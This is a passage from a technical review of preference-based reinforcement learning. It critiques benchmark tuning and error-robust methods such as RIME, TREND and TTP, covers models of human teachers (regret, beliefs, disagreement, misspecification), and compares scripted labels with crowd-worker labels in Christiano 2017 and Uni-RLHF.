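Lee and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of every algorithm separately for each environment. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate or the number of queries in a session. For PrefPPO on Meta-World, the paper lists some of the candidates: four intervals between sessions and five session sizes, which make twenty combinations.

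Lee and colleagues do not say which measure they used to choose among the candidates. The obvious choice is the true return or success rate, since the benchmark computes it anyway. If they used it, the methods also received information about the true reward that the query budget doesn't count.

A user who has only a person's judgements can't tune this way. The learned return is a bad substitute, because an agent that exploits an error in the learned reward also gets a high learned return. Checking the network on answers held back from training is easy, but it can't show which policy settings work. The remaining option is to train an agent with each setting and have a person watch the results. Judging twenty finished agents takes little time, but training each one would require its own queries. At 10,000 queries per agent, twenty agents would take 222 hours of labelling before the first reported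 run.

Published settings don't entirely solve the problem either. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues kept SAC's original hyperparameters. Their learning rates for Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and the arm tasks match those Cheng and colleagues list for SAC trained on the true reward, and the rates differ fivefold between the two walking tasks. Somebody probably found that these rates suit these tasks by looking at the true return, so a user with a new task would have to guess the rate.

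Evidence from related fields suggests that this could matter a good deal. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) studied variants of PPO and concluded that some reported improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the amount of tuning can change the ranking of algorithms, and that the most important setting can differ between environments. In a closer parallel, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) reports that agents learning from a fixed set of recorded data did better when tuned by trial in the real environment than when tuned by a rule that used only their own value estimates.

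The bias may be small in some cases. *ResponseRank* (2025), on reward models for language models, reports manual tuning on the same benchmark it uses for its scores. It acknowledges that this could make the absolute scores optimistic, but argues that the effect is limited because the tuning was light and all the methods shared the same settings. B-Pref's methods did not share settings, so this argument applies less well to its comparison of PEBBLE with PrefPPO. Tuning on two of the tasks and reporting scores on the other two would be a fairly easy way to measure the bias.

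### RIME and higher error rates

Cheng and colleagues built their method, RIME, to cope with the Mistake teacher, and raised its error rate from 10% to as much as 30%. RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. For each answer it computes −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward network gave to that answer, and then does one of three things:

- If the value is below a moving threshold, RIME trains on the answer.
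- If it is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version. This happens when the network gave the answer a probability below one in a thousand.
- If it lies in between, RIME leaves the answer out.

The moving threshold is looser early in training, when the network's predictions are poor. On Walker-walk it settles at 0.97, so RIME ends up trusting any answer that the network gives a probability of at least 38%. Before the first query, RIME also trains the reward network to predict the exploration reward, so that when the reward changes, the agent doesn't lose what it learned while exploring.

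Averaged over five error rates from 10% to 30%, RIME's return was 838 on Walker-walk, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on Quadruped-walk, compared with 209. Its success rate was 86% on Button Press, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, and 52% on Sweep Into, compared with 19%. The two methods tied on Cheetah-run.

The same experiments are a good argument for testing with imperfect teachers. SURF, RUNE and MRN, later methods that aim to learn more from fewer queries, each scored below PEBBLE on all six tasks with the Mistake teacher. With Oracle, MRN had scored above PEBBLE on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and Hammer, so researchers who tested only with Oracle would have ranked MRN higher.

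RIME's headline results need careful interpretation because Cheng and colleagues gave the methods more queries at higher error rates. They held the query budget constant in a separate test. The last column of the table shows the results at a 30% error rate when they raised the budget.

| Task and budget | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 30% errors, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 500 queries | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 (1,000 queries) |
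| Quadruped-walk, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 (4,000) |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% (20,000) |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 58.5% (80,000) |

RIME performs well at the original budgets when 20% of answers are wrong. At 30%, much of its robustness comes from extra answers, and a single run on Hammer takes 80,000 queries, or 89 hours of labelling. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off as a limitation, along with the several hyperparameters the filter adds. They checked these hyperparameters on Walker-walk at a 30% error rate, a condition also included in their main results.

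They also left out Stoc, although it was one of the two teachers that reduced performance the most in B-Pref. RIME's filter seems poorly suited to Stoc, whose errors fall mostly on pairs with similar totals. If the network correctly gives each answer to such a pair a probability of about 50%, either answer scores −ln 0.5, or 0.69. This is below the Walker-walk threshold of 0.97, so RIME would accept the wrong answer as well as the right one. Mistake's errors are easier to filter because some fall on lopsided pairs, where the network can give the wrong answer a low probability.

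### TREND adds demonstrations

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, raised Mistake's error rate to 40%. They tested three Meta-World tasks (Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer) with five runs each, but no walking tasks. TREND trains three reward networks in a ring. Each network selects the 60% of answers that best fit its own predictions, and the next network trains on them. The idea is that a network is less likely to repeat another's mistakes than its own.

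TREND also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations, which it imitates before and during training. With these it reached a success rate above 80% on all three tasks at a 40% error rate. Much of the gain comes from the demonstrations. On Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely, the ring of networks alone reached about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised this to about 90%. The ring also contributes, since TREND still did better when Huang and colleagues gave PEBBLE and RIME the same demonstrations. But a query budget doesn't include demonstrations, so a score that uses even one is not comparable with B-Pref's scores. For many tasks, people use preferences because nobody can demonstrate the behaviour.

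The 60% selection rate is another setting that a user would struggle to choose. Huang and colleagues suggest matching it to the estimated share of correct answers, which is 60% when the error rate is 40%. A user would have to estimate the error rate, whereas benchmark researchers know it because they set it. If the error rate is 20%, keeping 60% of the answers discards at least a quarter of the correct ones.

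Huang and colleagues also replaced the script with a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compared rendered images of the segments. On Drawer Open, its labels differed from those of the true reward 36% of the time, and TREND reached a success rate of about 90%. On the other two tasks, the error rate was as high as 50%, and every method performed poorly.

### Benchmark use in 2026

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with errors that depend on the clips. They kept Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk and added Cheetah-run, with error rates from 10% to 40% and five runs per condition. One of their teachers reverses the answers on the pairs of clips that the reward network scores most similarly, so its errors are concentrated where RIME's filter has the least evidence for detecting them.

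On Cheetah-run at a 30% error rate, RIME's return fell from 473 with randomly placed errors to 182 with errors on close pairs. At 40% it fell from 309 to 2. Quadruped-walk showed a smaller drop at 30%, from 313 to 195. On Walker-walk, the return was higher with errors on close pairs (498) than with random errors (363). An error on a close pair is harder to detect but does less harm, because the two clips are about equally good. Li and colleagues do not establish why the balance between these effects differs between tasks.

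They also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of the conditions on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk. Many of the gaps between methods are small compared with the variation between runs, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the results are evidence against assuming that a method that handles Mistake at a 30% error rate will also handle other types of error at that rate.

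Baseline results also differ between papers. With random errors at 30%, Li and colleagues report a return of 363 for RIME on Walker-walk, while Cheng and colleagues report 741 with what appears to be the same budget of 1,000 queries. Both figures are averages over five runs, and the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so some difference in the set-up must account for it. The gap is also larger than most of the differences between methods in either paper.

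A further experiment shows that a teacher's error rate means little unless we know which comparisons the teacher got wrong. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, as the teacher for CartPole, in which the agent has to keep a pole upright. The model's answers were wrong 46% of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed, but the agent still learned the task and reached a return of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, and it was usually right when one pole was clearly more upright than the other.

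Other recent papers use parts of the benchmark without its training loop. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) adds errors to the labels for four Quadruped tasks and finds that every preference-based method declines as the error rate approaches 50%. This is unavoidable with random reversals, because at 50% the answers contain no information. *PrefMoE* (2026) keeps five Meta-World tasks, adds walking and maze tasks from another collection, and adapts RIME as a baseline. Both papers work offline, from a fixed set of answers collected in advance. They can test whether a reward network tolerates bad labels, but they can't test the parts of PEBBLE that made the most difference on Quadruped-walk, because the agent never explores to produce better clips and the method never chooses a query.

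## Human judgements that the scripts do not model

A person's answers can depart from the true reward randomly or systematically. More queries help when the errors are random but make matters worse when they are systematic.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose the robot in Walker-walk can walk in two ways. A brisk gait with a slight forward lean earns a reward of 0.9 per step, or 45 over a 50-step segment. A slower, perfectly upright gait earns 0.75 per step, or 37.5 over the segment. One teacher reverses 10% of the oracle's answers at random, as B-Pref's Mistake teacher does. Another always prefers the more upright robot, even when it is slower.

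The random teacher gives the wrong answer about these gaits 10% of the time. The majority of five answers is wrong 0.9% of the time, and the majority of eleven 0.03%. Training the reward network on many answers has a similar effect to taking a majority. The network's loss is lowest when it gives the brisk gait a 90% chance of being preferred. The brisk gait's learned total is then 2.2 points higher than the slow gait's, which is the right order. The upright teacher gives the wrong answer every time, so the loss keeps falling as the network raises the slow gait's total further above the brisk gait's, and each extra answer strengthens the wrong order. An agent that learns to maximize this reward will have a true return of 750 instead of 900.

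The upright teacher can still look more accurate than the random one. If only 5% of the queries compare these gaits and it agrees with the oracle on all the others, its error rate is half the random teacher's. Its bias rarely matters early in training, when most pairs show stumbling and falling, but it starts to matter once the agent can walk both ways.

Whether the upright teacher is making an error is also debatable. If the person wants a steady robot, the slow gait is the right result, but the benchmark gives it a lower score because its formula rewards speed. A score based on the true reward can't distinguish a biased teacher from one who wants something else.

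In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) observed both patterns with simulated teachers on Walker-walk. When two teachers were reliable and three guessed, about 30% of the answers were wrong. The return of the paper's method was only 263 after 500 comparisons, but it recovered with 3,000 to 5,000. When teachers who preferred the worse segment dominated the group, the return did not recover with more comparisons.

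### Errors that depend on the clips

Many human errors probably fall between these cases, because some clips are harder to compare than others. Li and colleagues, whose tests of RIME came up in the previous section, scripted several teachers of this kind:

- With similarity noise, the teacher errs more often when the two clips are alike. Li and colleagues measure likeness either directly, as the distance between the clips' states and actions, or after an encoder network has compressed each clip into a short list of numbers.
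- With trajectory-feature noise, errors depend on how much the clips differ in some visible feature. The experiments use the torque at the robot's joints, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and confuse a viewer.
- With margin noise, described earlier, the teacher errs on the pairs that the reward network scores most alike.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the others.

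The printed formula for torque noise must omit a step that the code contains. The formula calculates the chance of reversing an answer from the first clip's torque minus the second's, and swapping the clips changes that chance from p to 1 − p. With pairs in random order, this would reverse half of all answers on average, but the experiments use rates of 10% to 40%.

The table shows RIME's return (mean and standard deviation over five runs) when 10% of the answers are wrong.

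| Where the errors fall | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 848 ± 99 | 652 ± 84 | 575 ± 270 |
| Similar clips (direct distance) | 777 ± 139 | 585 ± 81 | 443 ± 134 |
| Clips with different torques | 905 ± 98 | 642 ± 65 | 568 ± 168 |
| Pairs the network scores alike | 918 ± 65 | 550 ± 222 | 460 ± 240 |
| Similar clips that the network also scores alike | 762 ± 134 | 562 ± 89 | 326 ± 179 |

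Li and colleagues tried three hybrids on each of the three tasks, and all nine averages at this error rate were below the result for random errors. Most of the individual gaps could be due to chance, and the three comparisons within each task share one baseline, but the direction is consistent. Torque noise made little difference at 10%.

The effect of confusing similar clips depends heavily on how similarity is measured. On Walker-walk at a 40% error rate, RIME's return was 120 with random errors, 360 with errors on clips that are close by direct distance, and 94 with errors on clips that are close by the encoder's measure. Clips that are close by direct distance usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Clips that are close by the encoder's measure can presumably still differ in reward. Nobody has established which measure better matches what a person finds confusing.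 Margin noise is even harder to interpret as a human trait, because a person doesn't know what the network predicts.

Li and colleagues tested only RIME's filter, and left out TREND because its code was not public. TREND also selects answers by how well they fit a network's predictions, so it may share RIME's weakness, though this is untested. Among the methods without a filter, SURF often did worst on Cheetah-run. It uses its own learned reward to label extra pairs, which could multiply a teacher's errors. RUNE was the most stable.

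Li and colleagues' evidence from vision-language models is mixed. In CartPole, the small Qwen model's errors did much less harm than random errors would have done, but the two larger models' errors did more. The 32-billion-parameter model was wrong 7% of the time and produced a return of −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate. The 72-billion-parameter model was wrong 0.8% of the time and produced a return of −46, compared with −23 for random errors. These results are from single runs. In a Meta-World football task, all three models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time and no agent learned to score. Li and colleagues conclude that language models err mainly on similar images, which fits the examples they inspected. They leave the question of how often people make the same errors to future user studies.

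### Judging decisions instead of totals

B-Pref's teachers all compare clips using the rewards inside them, as does the Bradley-Terry model used to train the reward network. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. They propose modelling preferences with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions.

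Let V(s) be the return that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, and r(A) the sum of the true rewards in segment A. If the environment involves no chance,

regret(A) = V(start of A) − [r(A) + V(end of A)].

A segment made up entirely of best actions has a regret of zero. The two models of the teacher are then

- summed reward: P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))
- regret: P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

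The first is the Bradley-Terry formula in a different form. The second has the same shape but compares regrets.

The summed-reward and regret models make different predictions in a simple game where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments both start five steps from the goal. In A the agent takes two steps towards it, and in B two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. A ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while B ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour A. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because only the second clip includes a penalty for damage, yet most people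 would surely prefer the second.

The same thing can happen in Walker-walk. A robot that walks well for 30 steps and then collapses might get a total reward of 27, while one that struggles up from the ground might get 8, so the oracle prefers the first. A person who thinks about what comes next may well prefer the second, and B-Pref would count that answer as wrong.

When chance is involved, the general version of regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

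To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues collected preferences about a delivery game on a grid from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost points for each move depending on the road surface. Regret predicted the preferences better than summed reward did. The game suits the regret model, though, since nothing in it is random and a person can see the best route. The model assumes that people recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true where people lack expertise. An unfamiliar robot with many joints is an obvious example.

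They also show that an oracle comparing total rewards can fail to provide information that the learner needs. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points the other half. On average, the risky action is better by half a point if the prize is 11 and worse by half a point if it is 9. In both cases the oracle prefers the prize to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so its answers cannot show which action to take, however many the learner collects. A regret-based teacher would favour the risky action in the first case, whatever its outcome, and the safe action in the second.

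A reward learned from totals has an arbitrary zero point, which causes a similar problem in tasks of variable length. If the game above added one point per step instead of subtracting one, the best policy would be to avoid the goal, but the oracle's answers would stay the same. B-Pref's walking tasks avoid this problem because their length is fixed.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but a network is trained as if they judged by summed reward. The network then approximates the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available, instead of the reward. An agent that maximises this quantity still acts well in an unchanged environment. But an action's advantage depends on the environment's layout, so the agent can act badly after the layout changes.

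Summed reward remains popular because, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explains, it is the simpler model to learn a reward with. Regret requires an estimate of V that has to be updated whenever the learned reward changes. Writing a regret-based teacher would be easier than learning a reward with the regret model, since a benchmark's designers can train an agent on the true reward and take V from it.

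### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret measures a clip against the best possible policy, but a teacher may not expect the agent to be that good. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best policy in the regret model with the policy the teacher believes the agent will follow.

One of their examples is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose, for illustration, that two clips start at the same place and lose the same number of points. One ends on the cliff road, three steps from the destination, and the other ends inland, six steps away. Each further step loses one point. Two teachers with the same goal watch both clips. The first imagines a perfect driver, expects −3 from the cliff road and −6 from the inland road, and prefers the cliff road. The second expects a 10%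 chance of a fall that loses 50 points, so she values the cliff road at about −8 and prefers the inland road.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real people's answers by asking each participant to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving over the same route, but one was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video.

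Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers balanced the groups at 46 each. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

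The evidence is suggestive but not especially strong. The analysis used only answers given with the highest confidence. The researchers say this removes careless responses, but it would be useful to know how the result changes without that filter. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and a language model rated the crash group's replies as more worried about safety, but a general fear of accidents could also explain those replies.

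They then tested what a teacher should believe about how often an agent acts randomly, using a grid with cliffs and an agent that takes a random action some fixed share of the time. Labels from a simulated teacher who knew this share gave the best return at three of the four levels tested. When half the agent's actions were random, the average return was −7.4 with the correct belief and −8.5 when the teacher assumed none were. At the 10% level, the correct belief did worse, with a return of 1.5 against 3.1. The largest loss came when the agent took no random actions but the teacher thought 30% would be random, which cut the return from 7.9 to 1.7.

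Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage in a simple case with error-free comparisons of single steps. If the teacher's estimate of an action's value is off by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99, an error of one point could lead to a loss of up to 100, so the guarantee is fairly weak.

In the preference loop, a teacher watches the agent improve from flailing to walking. A human teacher might reject a risky movement early on but prefer the same movement later, once the robot seems able to control it. B-Pref's Oracle would give the same answer both times. PEBBLE keeps all earlier answers and trains on them together, so its data could contain contradictions even if the human teacher was careful.

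### When teachers disagree

B-Pref has one true reward per task, so two error-free teachers can't disagree. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 30 scripted users who can disagree without making errors. The researchers scored clips of four simulated walking robots from 0 to 1 on three qualities, which for two of the robots were energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. Each user weights the qualities differently and labels a clip good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5.

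Suppose a clip scores 0.8 for efficiency, 0.5 for posture and 0.2 for regularity. A user who weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the clip 0.68 and calls it good, while a user who weights them at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives it 0.32 and calls it bad. Their labels conflict, so a method that pools them may treat the disagreement as noise, although neither user made a mistake.

Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward network best explains that user's labels and retraining each group's network, mostly on its own members' labels. It trains one agent per group. Each user labelled only 50 or 100 clips. When PREC formed five groups from 50 labels per user, its groups matched the users' true weights better than any alternative did. Its silhouette score, a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, was 0.54. The best alternative scored 0.27, even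 though it had direct access to the three qualities and PREC did not.

Results for a population of users also need a different kind of score. Kim and colleagues report the users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. For the Ant robot, PREC's average was 0.47, but the least satisfied 30% averaged 0.17, a gap that a single normalised return would not show. PREC with three or five groups scored higher than both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user. This largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels with errors adapted from B-Pref's teachers.

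These users are still quite unlike people. They all care about the same three qualities, differ only in how they weight them, and apply those weights consistently before the errors are added. They also rate single clips, so the results may not carry over to comparisons. Kim and colleagues plan to test with real preferences and physical robots.

Hosseini and colleagues study a harsher kind of disagreement. Their teachers are reliable, random or adversarial, the last meaning that they systematically prefer the worse segment. The method, called TTP, learns a trust value α for each teacher along with the shared reward, and predicts that teacher's answers as

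P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [R(A) − R(B)])).

TTP uses a teacher's answers as given when α is positive, ignores them when α is zero and reverses them when α is negative, so it can learn from a teacher who is consistently wrong. On Sweep Into, with one adversarial teacher out of four, TTP reached a success rate of about 85%, RIME reached roughly half of that, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. In Walker-walk with 500 comparisons, replacing a random teacher with an adversarial one raised TTP's return from 263 to 533, because reversed answers contain information that random guesses lack.

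TTP's predictions stay the same if the learned reward and every trust value change sign, but an agent trained on the reversed reward will do the opposite of what it should. TTP starts with equal trust in every teacher, so the majority determines which sign it learns. In simulations, it learned the correct sign in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one adversarial teacher, and the wrong sign in every run with one reliable teacher and three adversarial ones.

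Teachers who always prefer the worse behaviour are probably rare, apart from people who misread the instructions. The upright teacher from the earlier example is more plausible, and TTP doesn't handle it well. This teacher agrees with the true reward on 95% of the queries, so it would get a high trust value, and TTP would accept its answers about the two gaits. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one number per teacher can't represent expertise that varies with the situation. If most teachers prefer an upright gait, the majority rule will also favour it.

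### How much a wrong model of the teacher costs

All these methods assume a model of how a person's goals produce answers or demonstrations, and that model will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate study this problem for learning from demonstrations in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem about the problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

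The pessimistic theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the demonstrator and any set of demonstrations. It shows that there is always some demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose demonstrations lead the learner to reward parameters with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The proof gives the demonstrator a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and under one particular reward the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a range one trillionth wide. This affects only about one choice in a thousand, so the person's choices nearly match the model's predictions. But if an action from that range appears in the data, it is overwhelming evidence for that reward, and a learner that uses the model without the quirk will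 miss it. Hong and colleagues think the quirk and the data are unlikely to coincide like this in practice, which seems right.

Their optimistic theorem rules out these quirks with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

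The divergence measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits, and is zero if the two are identical. The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error.

The guarantee can be very loose, however. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence for a person who discounts the future more than the model assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.9, the limit is 900, which would allow almost any error in the reward.

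Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid tasks and a Lunar Lander game, they gave simulated demonstrators various biases, such as underestimating how often a move goes astray. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the assumed model diverged from the demonstrator's behaviour. They also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these people.

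This is a limited test. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, while a reward network has thousands of adjustable weights. The assumed model of the person also moved in a straight line towards the correct one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is close to human behaviour but wrong in another direction. The researchers also assumed that perfect knowledge of the person would identify the reward uniquely, which is often false. They recommended studying wrong models and non-unique rewards together, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies both.

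An average divergence may also hide the errors that matter most. The upright teacher differs from the oracle on only 5% of the pairs, but the trained agent's choice of gait depends on those pairs. Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward's parameters for a related reason. They point out that a small disagreement between rewards can have large effects in some environments, so one cannot bound the agent's performance without knowing the environment in which it will act.

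Irrational behaviour can also make a reward easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some departures from rationality help inference and others hinder it, when the learner knows their type and strength. A perfectly rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, while an irrational person's behaviour may vary more with the size of the reward. With B-Pref's teachers, for example, a learner that knows β can infer the size of the reward gap in a pair from Stoc's error rate on that pair, but can infer only the order from Oracle's answers.

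When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every person as noisily rational, this wrong assumption did much more damage than changing from one kind of irrationality to another. In one grid example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one further away. A learner that assumes foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as large as the distant one.

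B-Pref's Myopic teacher could be much less harmful to a method that accounted for the teacher's discount. PEBBLE counts all steps equally, so when Myopic prefers a segment with a lower total reward because it ends well, PEBBLE can fit the answer only by distorting the reward. If its network applied the same discount when adding up each segment's rewards, the correct rewards would fit the answer. Researchers can look up a scripted teacher's discount, but they would have to estimate a person's from the same answers that they use to learn the reward.

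## What changes when people give the labels

Researchers can test directly how much human judgement matters by training the same method twice on the same task, once on a script's answers and once on people's. Few have done this, because collecting people's answers takes hours of their time. The results of the two runs are closer than the previous section might suggest, but they depend a good deal on the instructions people received.

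### The first comparison

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted answers in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks. They gave their method 700 human answers per task and, in separate runs, 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted ones. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than scripted ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did significantly better than scripted ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped the agent learn. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage may have come from the instruction, and a script that gave more weight to standing upright might have done just as well.

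On Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels mostly did as well as those trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. They often matched those trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested this was because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

These results are hard to generalise from because each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages over several. One author also labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short, and contractors who knew nothing about the method labelled the rest.

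### Uni-RLHF and its crowd

Later researchers compared human and scripted labels directly. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced a reward network that weighs the steps of a clip by importance. They also collected small batches of expert labels. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) cite that paper as evidence that human and scripted labels often disagree and that scripted labels may be misleading. But the CartPole experiment showed that a disagreement rate is a poor guide to the agent's eventual performance.

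Yuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They paid about 100 people, none with experience of reinforcement learning or robotics, to label clips from 30 tasks. For 29 of the tasks, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips per task. At four seconds per pair, all 58,000 would take about 64 hours. The walking clips last four seconds and are 200 steps long, four times the length of B-Pref's.

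All the main experiments are offline. The agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, and the trained network supplies the rewards, so the workers never saw an agent improve.

The researchers took great care over label quality. They gave each worker a description of the task, rules for judging it and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. They also did two rounds of filtering. They compared the workers' answers with a small set of expert labels and discarded those below an accuracy threshold. They checked labels as they came in and revised the task descriptions when they saw common problems.

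To test these measures, they labelled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left and asked crowd workers to label samples of them. Accuracy rose significantly when the workers saw the examples, and rose again with the filter, reaching 98% agreement with the experts. But a filter that discards labels for disagreeing with experts will raise agreement with experts almost by definition. It removes careful workers who want something different from the car as well as careless ones.

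The rules also left the workers little room for judgement. For the left turn, a car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without a collision beats one that leaves the road or crashes. Otherwise the faster car wins, and workers may call the pair equal if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program could apply these rules, and for most of the Atari games the main instruction was to prefer the clip with the higher score, as a scripted teacher does.

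The walking rules differ more from the true reward. Labelers were told to prefer a robot that walks normally over one that walks on one leg or looks about to fall, even if the second robot travels further. This resembles the upright teacher in the previous section, but here the preference was an instruction, so a filter based on expert labels would tend to preserve it.

### Scripted and crowd results in Uni-RLHF

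Yuan and colleagues first compared the labels on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for offline learning. Its scores are based on the true reward and run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The table gives averages over the datasets in each group, with three seeds (independent training runs) per dataset. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are offline learning algorithms. The plain reward network scores each step separately, while the transformer takes earlier steps into account.

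| Datasets | Algorithm | Plain network, scripted | Plain network, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (9) | IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| | CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| | TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze (6) | IQL | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| | CQL | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| | TD3BC | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
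| Adroit (9) | IQL | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| | CQL | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| | TD3BC | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

IQL, the most consistent of the three algorithms, always scores higher with scripted labels than with human ones, but by no more than about four points. This is the paper's best evidence that scripts are a reasonable substitute for people.

Some individual datasets show much larger differences than the averages. On recordings from a partly trained one-legged hopper, the plain network with IQL scored 70 with scripted labels and 87 with crowd labels. The transformer scored 64 with scripted labels and only 23 with crowd labels. With crowd labels, the choice of network changed the score by 64 points, far more than the average difference between people and scripts.

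Nearly all of the four-point gap on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, comes from a single dataset. On expert recordings of the hand hammering a nail, scripted labels scored 127 and crowd labels scored 91. The crowd result has a standard deviation of 62, which would fit two runs near 127 and one near 19. The paper's list of labelled datasets leaves out all three Adroit expert datasets, including this one, so it is unclear where their crowd labels came from. On the six Adroit datasets on the list, crowd labels average 21.1 and scripted labels 19.3. Four of these six score below 7 with either kind of label and about as low with the true reward, so they are little use for telling good labels from bad ones.

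The AntMaze results are also less informative than they look. A four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A scripted teacher can't choose between two clips that both stop short of the goal, but a person can see which robot is closer, so we would expect crowd labels to have a clear advantage. With IQL, however, scripted labels, crowd labels and the true reward all average between 56 and 59, which suggests that the labels made little difference (we discuss datasets where this happens in the section after next).

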